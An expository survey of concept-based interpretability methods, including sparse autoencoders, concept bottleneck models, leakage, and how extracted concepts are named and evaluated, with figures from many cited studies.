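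Lists of concepts for language models are often longer. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with roughly 16,000 to a million entries, of which about 10 to 150 are active at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 65,536 entries, with 128 active at a time, for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. The user has to choose the number of entries, how many are active, the layer, the place within the layer and the text to train on. No setting is correct for every purpose, which is one reason large releases offer several lists for the same layer.

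The computing needed to train an autoencoder varies greatly. In *Aligned Training* (2026), training one with a list of about 4,000 to 65,000 entries on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics card. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders for medical text that also needed only 49 million tokens, though the largest had about a million entries. For a list of that length in its first Gemma Scope collection, Google DeepMind used 16 billion tokens, over 300 times as much text, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The lists may well differ in quality, however.

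Covering a whole model is even more expensive, because every layer needs its own autoencoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, wrote that the cost of a comprehensive set limited research outside industry, and released theirs so that others would not have to train one. For the successor, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. A developer who uses a Gemma model can download the results for free. A hospital that has built its own model can't use them, because the directions are specific to the model they came from. It could, however, train a small autoencoder for one layer, which would need an amount of computing closer to that of the 13-minute runs.

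Sorting the entries takes far longer than with the other methods. At one minute per entry, a list of 16,000 would take a person nearly seven working weeks, and a list of a million about eight years. Some of that time would be spent on duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares training methods on a small language model, with lists of about 3,000 entries. One method's list had no duplicates, another's had 161, and a third's had 517. To save time, researchers often have a language model name the entries, and people look only at those that seem relevant.

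### Asking a language model for concepts

Developers can also avoid hand labels by asking a language model for concepts. They give it the class names and ask which visible features distinguish the classes. For "robin", the reply might include "red breast" and "thin beak", so the concepts have names from the start. A vision-language model then scores each photo for each concept. It represents images and phrases as points in a shared space, and the closer a photo lies to "red breast", the higher its score for that concept. The concept values in a concept bottleneck model can be these scores or the outputs of a network trained to reproduce them.

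Label-free concept bottleneck models and LaBo, both from 2023, use a language model to list concepts for each class. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) points out that such concepts depend on neither the data nor the model. The language model receives class names but not the training photos or any classifier's activations, so it would propose the same list for two classifiers that worked in completely different ways. The list for basketball might well include "jersey", but only because people who write about basketball mention jerseys, which is not evidence that a particular classifier relied on them.

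The weights of a label-free concept bottleneck show only how that model uses its own concept scores. An organisation that wants to know why its existing classifier rejected a loan or flagged a scan therefore can't find out by building a bottleneck alongside it.

Generating concepts from text causes practical problems too. According to Gong and colleagues, the lists often include things that no photo can show, such as the taste of a food or the behaviour of a bird. The vision-language model will still produce a score for "sweet taste", because it can place any phrase in its embedding space. It may also be poor at detecting visible concepts, such as colours or the relative positions of objects. If the photos come from an unusual population, a list based on general knowledge may miss the features that vary within that population.

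Gong and colleagues propose a compromise in which concepts start from patterns in the model but get their wording from outside it. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a vision-language model, find the images that most activate each entry, and have other models describe those images and suggest phrases. A language model then scores the phrases, and an algorithm selects a set from which it can closely rebuild the original activations.

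In one of their filters, they instruct the language model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as concepts that describe the background. This is sensible for building a new classifier that people will find reasonable, but it would be a mistake when investigating an existing one, because a developer would need to know if it relies on the background. The same filter might have removed the concept of hands from those found in the photos of frogs.

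Computation is rarely the main burden, and Gong and colleagues ran their experiments on consumer graphics cards. The developer has to choose the prompts, the models, the filtering rules and the number of concepts. In Gong and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved with more concepts but nearly levelled off at 300, and 50 gave reasonable results. People must also check the list for phrases that are repetitive, wrong or describe something that can't be seen, and in specialised fields this takes an expert. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely, so a dermatologist might have to rewrite much of the list.

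### Why images are easier than other data

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE only on images, because grouping parts of an image into meaningful units is simple. In research published up to July 2023, Poeta and colleagues list seven methods that extract concepts from already trained models without labels. Six work on images, one of which also handles text, and the seventh works on video. None was designed for tables or time series.

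Images have two advantages for automatic concept extraction. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so even a crude algorithm can cut out a wheel. The wheel is still recognisable once cut out, so a person can glance at ten segments and see what they share.

Although text is already divided into words, a word is often the wrong unit for a concept. An urgent tone, for example, belongs to a whole message, and the word "now" may or may not be a sign of it. Extracting concepts from text therefore involves choosing how much text to treat as one unit. *Beyond Token Scale* compares autoencoders that use single tokens with ones that use longer chunks. Checking the extracted concepts is also slower than with images, because someone has to read the passages and work out which of their many similarities is relevant.

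Tables have no equivalent of an image region that an algorithm could cut out, because the order of their columns means nothing. In a patient's record, the column next to "age" might be "blood pressure" or "postcode". An algorithm can still group patients with similar activations, but whoever interprets the group sees rows of numbers in different units. However, doctors often understand the column names, which makes feature attribution more useful for tables than for pixels and reduces the need to extract concepts.

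In time series such as heart recordings, neighbouring values belong together, but it is often unclear where a meaningful segment begins and ends. A pattern may last a fraction of a second or several hours. A non-expert can't recognise it as they would a wheel, so naming an extracted concept may require a cardiologist. One method in Poeta's survey explains time-series models, but it uses predefined concepts, which an expert has already named.

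## Whether the extracted concepts are good enough

A factorisation set to find 25 concepts will return 25, even if a person would recognise only ten of them. Somebody has to check the output separately for coherence, completeness, faithfulness and stability, because concepts can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a group of zebra stripes can be obvious to everyone but play no part in the model's prediction, and a set of directions can recover all of a model's accuracy although nobody can tell what any of them stands for. A method is stable if it returns much the same concepts when someone repeats it with different example images or a different random starting point.

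### Whether people see what the examples share

The usual check on coherence is the intruder test. Researchers show a person several examples of one concept and one from elsewhere, and ask for the odd one out. With five images, guessing would be right 20% of the time. If people do much better than that, the concept's examples probably have something visible in common.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, ran this test with 72 people. Their model, LCBM, classifies images through concepts that it learns without labels, and they compared it with an earlier model of the same kind, BotCL. Each person answered 18 questions, half about each model. Some questions asked people to find the intruder among five images, with "None" counted as a wrong answer, and others asked which image belonged with four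 examples of a concept. People were more accurate with LCBM's concepts, and the largest differences were 25% for finding the intruder and 64% for completing the set.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the person has found the concept. In one of the study's sample questions, the intruder was the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat, so two people could pick the same image for different reasons. The test also uses only the images that activate a concept most strongly. One of LCBM's concepts seemed to stand for trucks, but it was also active in a photo of a turtle.

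Checking coherence in text takes more reading. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models for part of this checking while training a text classifier, ECO-Concept. The classifier learns 20 concepts without labels, each of which highlights certain words. One language model reads the ten passages where a concept is most active and summarises what the highlighted words have in common. Another uses the summary to mark matching words in new passages. The more these marks differ from the concept's own highlights, the larger the penalty in training, which pushes the classifier towards concepts that people can put into words.

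This helped, but it did not make every concept meaningful. Across seven collections of reviews, news, tweets and scientific citations, a language model found a clear meaning in 60% to 85% of the concepts. Forty-two people also took an intruder test, in which they picked the odd one out of four texts and guessing would give 25%. With ECO-Concept's concepts, they were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 35% to 85% for three earlier methods. On the tweets, ECO-Concept led two of those methods by less than two percentage points.

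Sun and colleagues also ran a forward-simulation test, in which people try to predict the model's output. Twenty-four people judged 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without explanations and then with them. ECO-Concept's explanations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.3% on the reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on the news. Part of the gain may come from the display, which showed how much each concept counted towards each class, so participants could partly read off the answer. Cockatiel, an older method based on matrix factorisation, reached 96.7% and 83.3%. With three people judging each text, it trailed ECO-Concept by one answer in 60 on the reviews and two in 60 on the news.

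Grobrügge and colleagues used a different task to test HU-MCD, the method that cuts images along the outlines of objects. They showed 41 people a photo with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten examples. Participants had to say which concept the region belonged to. Because the concepts came from the same class, they had to tell a zebra's ear from its leg, for example, rather than from an unrelated object such as a wheel. Random guessing would again be correct 20% of the time.

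| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

People found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but often gave several concepts of the same class the same description, which explains why they did so badly at matching. Even with HU-MCD, participants could not recognise about a third of the concepts, although the ten classes were everyday things such as zebras and police vans. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised all the matching scores slightly.

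### Whether the same concepts come back

An explanation is supposed to describe the model, so it shouldn't change much when an analyst swaps one reasonable set of example images for another. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that it can change almost completely. They took a model that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, using a different collection of labelled photos (the probe dataset) each time. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, and plaything and road with the second.

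Other methods had the same problem. One labels individual units of the network with concepts, and 60 of the 123 units examined got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labeled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted TCAV directions for 32 concepts on each collection. The cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept averaged about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet most of these directions were good at separating photos with the concept from photos without it. A high detection score for "ceiling" therefore doesn't show that an analyst has found the one direction the model uses for ceilings.

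A likely cause is that the collections contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the photos in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but a hospital might then have to label its own scans. Their experiments used predefined concepts. Automatic extraction does not need labels, but it still starts from a probe dataset, so a different selection of images could change its results too.

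In the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) shows that a concept direction can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. For instance, examples with stripes only on the left may yield a direction for "stripes on the left". Directions for concepts that often occur together, such as red and triangle in a set of artificial images, can overlap. Directions for the same concept in two layers may not have the same effect. Nicolson recommends computing directions for several layers and checking related concepts against each other.

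Researchers can isolate the role of chance in sparse autoencoders by training them on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two autoencoders of about 32,000 entries each, trained on a small language model. They paired the entries one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both halves of the autoencoder, the one that reads the activations and the one that rebuilds them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

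Adding more runs increased the number of matches only slowly. After nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a typical list still had no match in any of the other eight lists. Overlap fell when the lists were longer or more entries were active at once. It rose with longer training and was higher for an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies that used this older type with shorter lists found more than 90% of entries in common, so the low figures don't apply to every autoencoder.

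Many of the unshared entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10. A developer who trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed it. A concept's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that, across several models, layers and list sizes, stable entries contributed most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable entries had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. Taken together, though, they tended to lie in the same regions of activation space in every run, which suggests that different runs can divide the same region into different entries. This is reassuring for a researcher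 who studies whole regions, but a user who looks at one entry at a time still sees something that might not return in the next run.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the autoencoder's weights during training and measures overlap much as Paulo and Belrose do. Paulo and Belrose cite another approach, which trains two autoencoders from different starting points and forces them to match. A developer could also train several autoencoders and keep only the entries that recur, but this would multiply the computation needed and discard some meaningful concepts.

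### Whether the concepts account for the model's accuracy

The formula for completeness corrects for guessing:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of full model − chance)

Suppose a model sorts photos into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy. Guessing would be 10% accurate, and predictions from the concepts alone are 70% accurate. The completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75, so the concepts account for three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

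Yeh and several co-authors proposed the score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). To get the accuracy from concepts, they calculate the value of every concept for each input and train a small network to turn these values back into the model's activations. The remaining layers of the original model then make a prediction from the rebuilt activations. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) writes this accuracy as

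max over g of Pr[ y = the class that h(g(c(x))) ranks first ]

where *c(x)* are the concept values, *g* is the small network, *h* is the rest of the original model and *y* is the correct class. Keeping *h* fixed ties the score to the model under examination. A completely new network might find uses for the concepts that the original model never learned. In practice, training may not find the best possible *g*, in which case the score comes out too low.

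Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. If the right answer is "yes" whenever exactly one of two concepts is present, each concept may be useless by itself, even though the pair has a completeness of 1. A set of meaningless concepts can also score highly. In a layer with 500 units, 500 random directions are almost always enough to rebuild the activations exactly, so their completeness would be 1.

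A low score means the model uses information the concepts leave out. There are two ways to include this information, and both make the explanation harder to read. The first is to add concepts, but most participants in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred to see no more than 32. When Sun and colleagues used more than 20 concepts, their classifier's accuracy barely improved, a smaller share of the concepts had a clear meaning, and more of them were duplicates.

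The second way is to let each concept carry more information, as LCBM does. With only 30 concepts, LCBM correctly classified 57.8% of photos from a set covering 200 kinds of object, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary network and 43.1% for a label-free concept bottleneck. But each of its concepts has 128 hidden numbers in addition to its on-or-off value, and those numbers determine how much the concept counts for a particular image. A user who reads that "flowers" is on therefore sees only a small part of what the classifier receives.

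MCD and HU-MCD instead measure completeness by the remainder, the part of the class score that their concepts leave out. This doesn't guarantee concepts people can understand either, since people often couldn't tell MCD's concepts apart.

### Whether the model uses the concepts

Researchers can test faithfulness by masking the image regions that belong to the most important concept, then the next, and recording how quickly the model's accuracy falls. They can also start with a blank image and restore the concepts in the same order. Grobrügge and colleagues ran both tests on 500 photos. HU-MCD's ranking was more faithful than ACE's and at least roughly as faithful as MCD's. ACE did little better than random in the restoration test, even though people had matched its regions at twice the rate of guessing.

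Ramaswamy and colleagues questioned the assumption, behind many explanations, that concepts are easier for a model to detect than the classes they explain. If a model recognises a bedroom partly by its bed, for example, beds should be easier to detect than bedrooms. They trained simple classifiers on a standard network's activations and scored how well these detected each concept and class, with 100% as a perfect score. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts meant to explain them, which ranged from 9.6% for screen doors to 39.9% for toilets.

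They conclude that explanations should include only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, because noisy labels make the bird attributes look harder to learn than they are, and a network can combine many weak clues into a confident answer. Still, a model that can barely detect screen doors probably doesn't rely on them much.

### Concept values with hidden information

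A concept bottleneck model may not avoid this problem, even though its final step receives only the concept values, because those values can carry information that the concepts' meanings don't cover. This is called leakage. For example, a model might give "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. A user reads both as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart.

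Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the true label of a concept, and *Ĉ* is the model's representation of it. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's version of "black wings" therefore reveals more about the species than the true label would. Leakage can also occur between concepts, for example if the value for "black wings" reveals the shape of the beak. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how this might happen. When researchers hid the part of an image that showed a concept, bottlenecks still gave values for that concept.

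Leakage makes interventions misleading. If a user confirms that a crow has black wings by changing the concept's score from 0.91 to 1, the concept is still marked as present, but the information about the species carried by the exact score is lost. An accurate correction can therefore make the prediction worse.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with pictures of two types of cartoon robot. They generated the robots, so they knew the true value of every concept and the rule that determined each robot's type. When the bottleneck learned the concepts in that rule, correcting all of them raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92%, above the 88% of an ordinary network. But when a vision-language model had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. For the three automated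 concept sets they tried, corrections lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy by about 5 to 15 points on average.

To find the cause, they rounded the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount because the model had been relying on the decimals. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

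The robot experiment also showed that interventions help less when the concept set is incomplete, because users can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. One version of the bottleneck had concepts for only the six shapes of foot in its training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes. After every listed concept was corrected, its predictions were correct for 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest.

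Accounts of the evidence conflict on whether rounding the values from the start limits leakage. Sinha and Zhang write that an early experiment found more leakage with yes-or-no values than with continuous ones. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the same experiment as evidence that continuous values let the final step use extra information. The second reading is easier to reconcile with the robots. A yes-or-no value has less room for hidden information, although some could still leak through where the model draws the line between "yes" and "no".

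### Bottlenecks that bypass their concepts

In some recent bottlenecks, the choice of concepts makes almost no difference. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to a simple property of the mathematics. Several designs, including label-free concept bottleneck models, multiply an image's activations *a* by one table of numbers to get the concept values, and multiply those by a second table to get the class scores:

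scores = W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a

Multiplying by two tables in a row is the same as multiplying by one combined table, so with enough concepts, the model can learn whatever it would have learned without them. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law, the bottleneck still recognised more than 85% of photos from 100 classes.

They fix this by adding a step between the activations and the concept values that sets negative numbers to zero, so the tables can no longer be combined into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowers the model's accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%, but guessing would give only 1%. Much of the accuracy evidently doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, and Tapli and colleagues say such models need further testing for leakage.

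They also suggest a way to check a concept set before training. If the concepts are relevant, a few should stand out in each image, while irrelevant ones should all get similar values. They measure this by entropy, which is lower when a few concepts dominate. For everyday objects, entropy was 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.57 with random strings. The check was much less decisive for birds, where entropy was 4.31 with attributes that people had labelled and 4.49 with concepts about Roman law.

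### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, though most researchers treat it as a defect to remove. If nobody labelled "scales", a bottleneck without leakage may have no reliable way to recognise a reptile. On bird photos, bottlenecks that limit leakage lost more accuracy than others as the number of concepts shrank. Extracting concepts automatically doesn't solve this, since label-free bottlenecks also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

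In this view, leakage is benign if it makes the model more accurate and users can still improve predictions by correcting concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well even when every concept is set to its true value, and reports that they can then benefit from leakage without becoming less accurate or harder to correct. The robot experiments are consistent with this, because they show the damage when a model depends on information that a correction destroys, and the proposed training is meant to prevent that dependence.

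The argument is weaker on what a user can learn from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics seldom define interpretability, and that even a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. The first point is fair, but the second goes too far. A leak-free bottleneck that lacks "scales" will misclassify some reptiles, but its final step uses only the concept values on the screen, so a user can follow how they led to the wrong answer. With leakage, the model may be right for a reason the screen doesn't show. A radiologist who mainly wants her corrections to improve the diagnosis might accept that, but a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused him would have less reason to.

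## Giving concepts names people can rely on

An extracted concept is a direction and a set of examples, without a name such as "beak". A developer can manage without a name for a while by keeping the examples open and referring to the concept by its number. A lay user normally sees the result for one photo or one application, and wants a name he can compare with that photo or application in a few seconds, repeat to somebody else or dispute in a complaint.

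But a name also suggests more than the examples show. Anyone who reads "beak" will expect the concept to cover every kind of beak they know, including kinds missing from the examples. A name therefore amounts to a prediction about new inputs, and it can be wrong in ways that looking at the examples won't reveal.

### What goes wrong with "beak"

Suppose an algorithm finds a concept in a collection of 10,000 photos, 400 of which show a beak. The concept is active in 100 photos, and 80 of those show a beak, so somebody names it "beak".

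| | Beak visible | No beak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept active | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Concept inactive | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The name is right for 80 of the 100 photos that activate the concept, a precision of 80%. But the concept picks up only 80 of the 400 beaks, a recall of 20%. Perhaps it stands for hooked shapes seen from the side, and the 20 photos without beaks show claws and curved tools.

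If a bird app lists "beak" for a photo, users will expect to see a beak, and they will be wrong about one time in five. They will be misled more often when the app doesn't list "beak", which happens for 320 of the 400 photos with beaks. Someone who uploads a clear picture of a sparrow may conclude that the app overlooked the beak and take another photo, although the app may have used the beak through some other concept. In a concept bottleneck model, a user might also set "beak" to zero to find out how the prediction would change without the beak, but this would remove only the influence of hooked beaks.

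The 20 photos without beaks are among the examples. But whoever chose the name had little chance of noticing the 320 missed beaks, which are scattered among 9,900 photos that nobody had a reason to open.

### Names from people

The simplest way to name a concept is to show people examples of it and ask them, but this works only if different people would choose roughly the same name. Elisha and colleagues measured this agreement when comparing their method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD. They asked 58 people to describe, in one or two words, every concept they recognised. They then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for words used in similar ways, and calculated the average cosine similarity between descriptions.

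| Method | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of names for the same concept | Similarity of names for different concepts in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The difference between the last two columns is more informative than either column alone. It was 0.24 for ConEx, but only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so with those two methods, people naming the same concept hardly agreed more than people naming different ones. The measure is crude, since words with opposite meanings, such as "left" and "right", are often used in similar ways. It also leaves out the concepts that people couldn't recognise, because nobody described those.

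This comparison favored ConEx because its concepts begin as phrases written by GPT-4o, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model then searches for image regions that match each phrase. People shown examples chosen to fit a phrase will naturally describe them with similar phrases. ACE and MCD start from the classifier's activations, so their lower scores better indicate how well people agree on concepts that weren't named in advance.

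People can also form the groups themselves. In a user study of an interactive-naming interface, participants grouped the image regions that mattered most to a network by how similar they looked. On both recognition tasks, a small number of groups was enough to explain the network's decisions, and different participants' groups agreed to a significant extent. People know what they meant by a group they made, so the name they give it is likely to fit. However, the network may still treat two of their groups as one, or divide a group in a way they can't see.

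Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, had online crowd workers name the concepts. Their system, SECA, uses heat maps to find the areas of each photo that influenced the classifier's prediction. Workers describe every object in those areas with a noun and, where it helps, an attribute such as a colour. SECA puts the descriptions in a table with a row for each photo, then uses statistical tools to find descriptions associated with a particular prediction. Developers can also test combinations, such as whether a classifier recognises ambulances by a cross together with a flashing light, which they couldn't do with a single name for a cluster of patches.

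Balayn and colleagues used crowd workers because the software they tried was too coarse. It outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it a bus, without identifying the stripes or lights. Newer segmentation models can pick out much smaller parts, which weakens this reason for using crowd workers. The heat maps that workers see are also ambiguous. A worker who sees a highlighted red cross will write "red cross", even if the classifier responded only to the colour.

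### Names from a fixed list

A program can name a concept by choosing from a list of words or categories. Concept induction takes two groups of images, such as those that activate a unit of the network and those that don't, and searches an existing hierarchy of categories for ones that fit the first group but not the second. An older algorithm for this, ECII, uses Wikipedia's categories.

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, compared ECII's explanations with those of GPT-4 and of people. They used 45 pairs of image groups, with eight photos of one kind of scene in each group. For each pair, they collected seven words or phrases from each source describing what the first group had and the second lacked. For one set of shop photos, the human list included "aisle", "market" and "shelf", while GPT-4's included "retail store", "cash register" and "shopping cart".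 Then 265 online participants, not counting those excluded for inattention, saw two lists at a time and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People and ECII | People | 83% |
| People and GPT-4 | People | 69% |
| GPT-4 and ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

The human lists had two advantages. Their writers saw the photos, whereas GPT-4 and ECII received only the names of the objects in them. The human lists also combined the work of three people, starting with the words all three had mentioned. A current model that could see the photos might well close much of the gap.

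The result also doesn't show whether a name accurately describes part of a network. Each group of photos came from one real category, such as a shop, so a sensible description always existed, but the images that activate a unit may not share a category. Dalal et al. (2026), in *Toward a neurosymbolic understanding of hidden neuron activations*, applied concept induction to units inside a network. They found that language models could also produce such explanations, with comparable performance and some trade-offs, and built a tool, ConceptLens, in which users can test their own images.

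Any fixed list of words may lack the right one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a unit that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. The probe dataset had no label for either, so two naming methods gave the unit related labels such as "trader name". A user who read that would look for a sign with the owner's name on it. The user can add a word to the list and have a segmentation model find matching regions in the images. The algorithm adopts the new word only if it matches the unit's activity better than the old one, so users cannot simply write in the explanation they want.

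### The nearest word to a direction

Vision-language models allow a shortcut. Because words and images share a space in these models, a program can name a concept after the word nearest to its direction, without looking at any examples. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built concept bottlenecks this way. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of such a model, CLIP, and gave each entry the name

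name = the word *v* in *V* with the highest cos(p, T(v))

where *p* is the entry's direction, *T(v)* is the point at which CLIP places the word *v*, and *V* is a list of 20,000 common English words. They then trained a classifier on the named concepts. The procedure needs no labels and costs almost nothing per concept, and the same concepts served four different classification tasks.

But the program chooses the nearest word on its list even when that word is far from the concept. Rao and colleagues found two concepts both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two terms to the list, the program chose them. When they removed "bridge", it named the concepts "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a well-known bridge of the matching type. In another case, a photo of a junkyard activated a concept called "toaster",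 apparently because of the corroded metal. A developer can guess how that happened, but a lay user would look for a toaster and, not finding one, would probably decide that the classifier was broken.

Rao and colleagues also asked people to rate the concepts. People gave lower ratings for how well a concept's images belonged together when the concept was farther from its word, so a developer could hide any concept whose nearest word is too far away. Some concepts with consistent images still had inaccurate names, which the researchers attribute partly to the limited list of words.

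Rough names can be adequate for sorting concepts. An analyst who wants to separate birds from backgrounds doesn't need to know whether "bridges" means an arch or a suspension bridge. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to tell land birds from water birds using photos in which each kind always appeared against its usual background. When the researchers kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy on photos without that pattern rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. When they removed those concepts instead, accuracy fell to 60.8%.

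When Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, they confirmed the main ideas but not the quality of the original results. Many of the concepts active in the model didn't match their names. Part of the disagreement may come from which concepts each team looked at, because Rao and colleagues illustrated their paper with concepts that lay close to their words. Byrman and colleagues also had less data. Only about 68% of the links to the original training photos still worked by February 2025, and they used a tenth of one of the classification datasets to save computation.

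To bring the concepts closer to their names, they continued training the autoencoder with an extra term that rewards each direction for lying close to its word. This raised the average cosine similarity to about 0.54. People in their user study found the new concepts more interpretable, but the classifier lost a little accuracy. With a much stronger reward, the similarity approached 1, where every concept would coincide with a word from the list. The list would then largely determine the concepts, removing the main reason for extracting them from the model.

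Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, changed the names instead. Their autoencoder learns broad concepts first and finer ones afterwards, so a later concept may hold only the detail that the broader ones leave out, and the word nearest to that detail is often the wrong name. When one concept is nearly always active wherever another is, they treat the first as the parent and use this relationship when choosing a name from a larger list. "Sailboat", for example, comes under a broader concept for boats. To check the names, they asked people to label the concepts in one or two words and measured how similar those labels were to the names. They conclude that the names are accurate, though this check relies on the same kind of word similarity as the one for ConEx.

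### Names from a language model

Most sparse autoencoders for text get their names from a language model, which writes a description after reading some examples. The procedure is much the same everywhere. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives one version:

1. Run 50,000 short passages through the model and record how active the concept is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

2. Take the 20 passages where it is most active, show five of them to GPT-4 with the scores, and ask for a description of what activates the concept.

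3. Give the description to a second model, along with five other highly active passages and five random ones, and ask it to predict the score of each token.

4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

In the third step, the second model stands in for a user who knows only the concept's name. If it can predict from the name where the concept will be active, the name presumably gives users the right information.

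A simpler test asks only whether the concept is active anywhere in a passage. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, SAEBench, works like this. With *M* passages, the score is

score = (1/M) · Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where *yₘ* is 1 if the concept is active in passage *m* and 0 if it isn't, *ŷₘ* is the judge's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for each correct answer.

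Testing concepts costs more than naming them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) named and tested 540 concepts for about $50, with $5 going to the names and $45 to the tests. At that price, a list of 16,000 concepts would cost about $1,500 and a list of a million over $90,000. This is still far cheaper than having a person spend a minute on each concept, but the cost gives developers a reason to skip the tests.

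The details of the naming procedure affect the names. For a model that handles both images and text, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding heat maps to the example images typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2 in early results. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. (For "beak", measured over the whole collection, it would be 0.32.) Without a heat map, the images don't show the naming model, or a person, which part of a busy picture matters.

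### What the scores leave out

These tests might miss the problem with "beak". A judge who predicts from that name which photos activate the concept will be right about 80 of the 100 active photos and, since most photos contain no bird, about 9,580 of the 9,900 inactive ones. The average of 80% and 97%, known as balanced accuracy, is 88%, which looks respectable even though the name misleads a bird app's users about four beaks in five. If the inactive photos in the test all showed beaks, the judge would get them all wrong and the score would drop to 40%. Random inactive examples make a test easy, and they are not the cases that users of a specialised product encounter.

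A test may also give away its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the tests behind Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts names for sparse-autoencoder concepts. In these tests, a language model reads a name and some passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the name. The program that prepared the passages marked an average of 3.6 tokens where the concept was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that used only the number of marks, not the name or the text. Across 500 concepts, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

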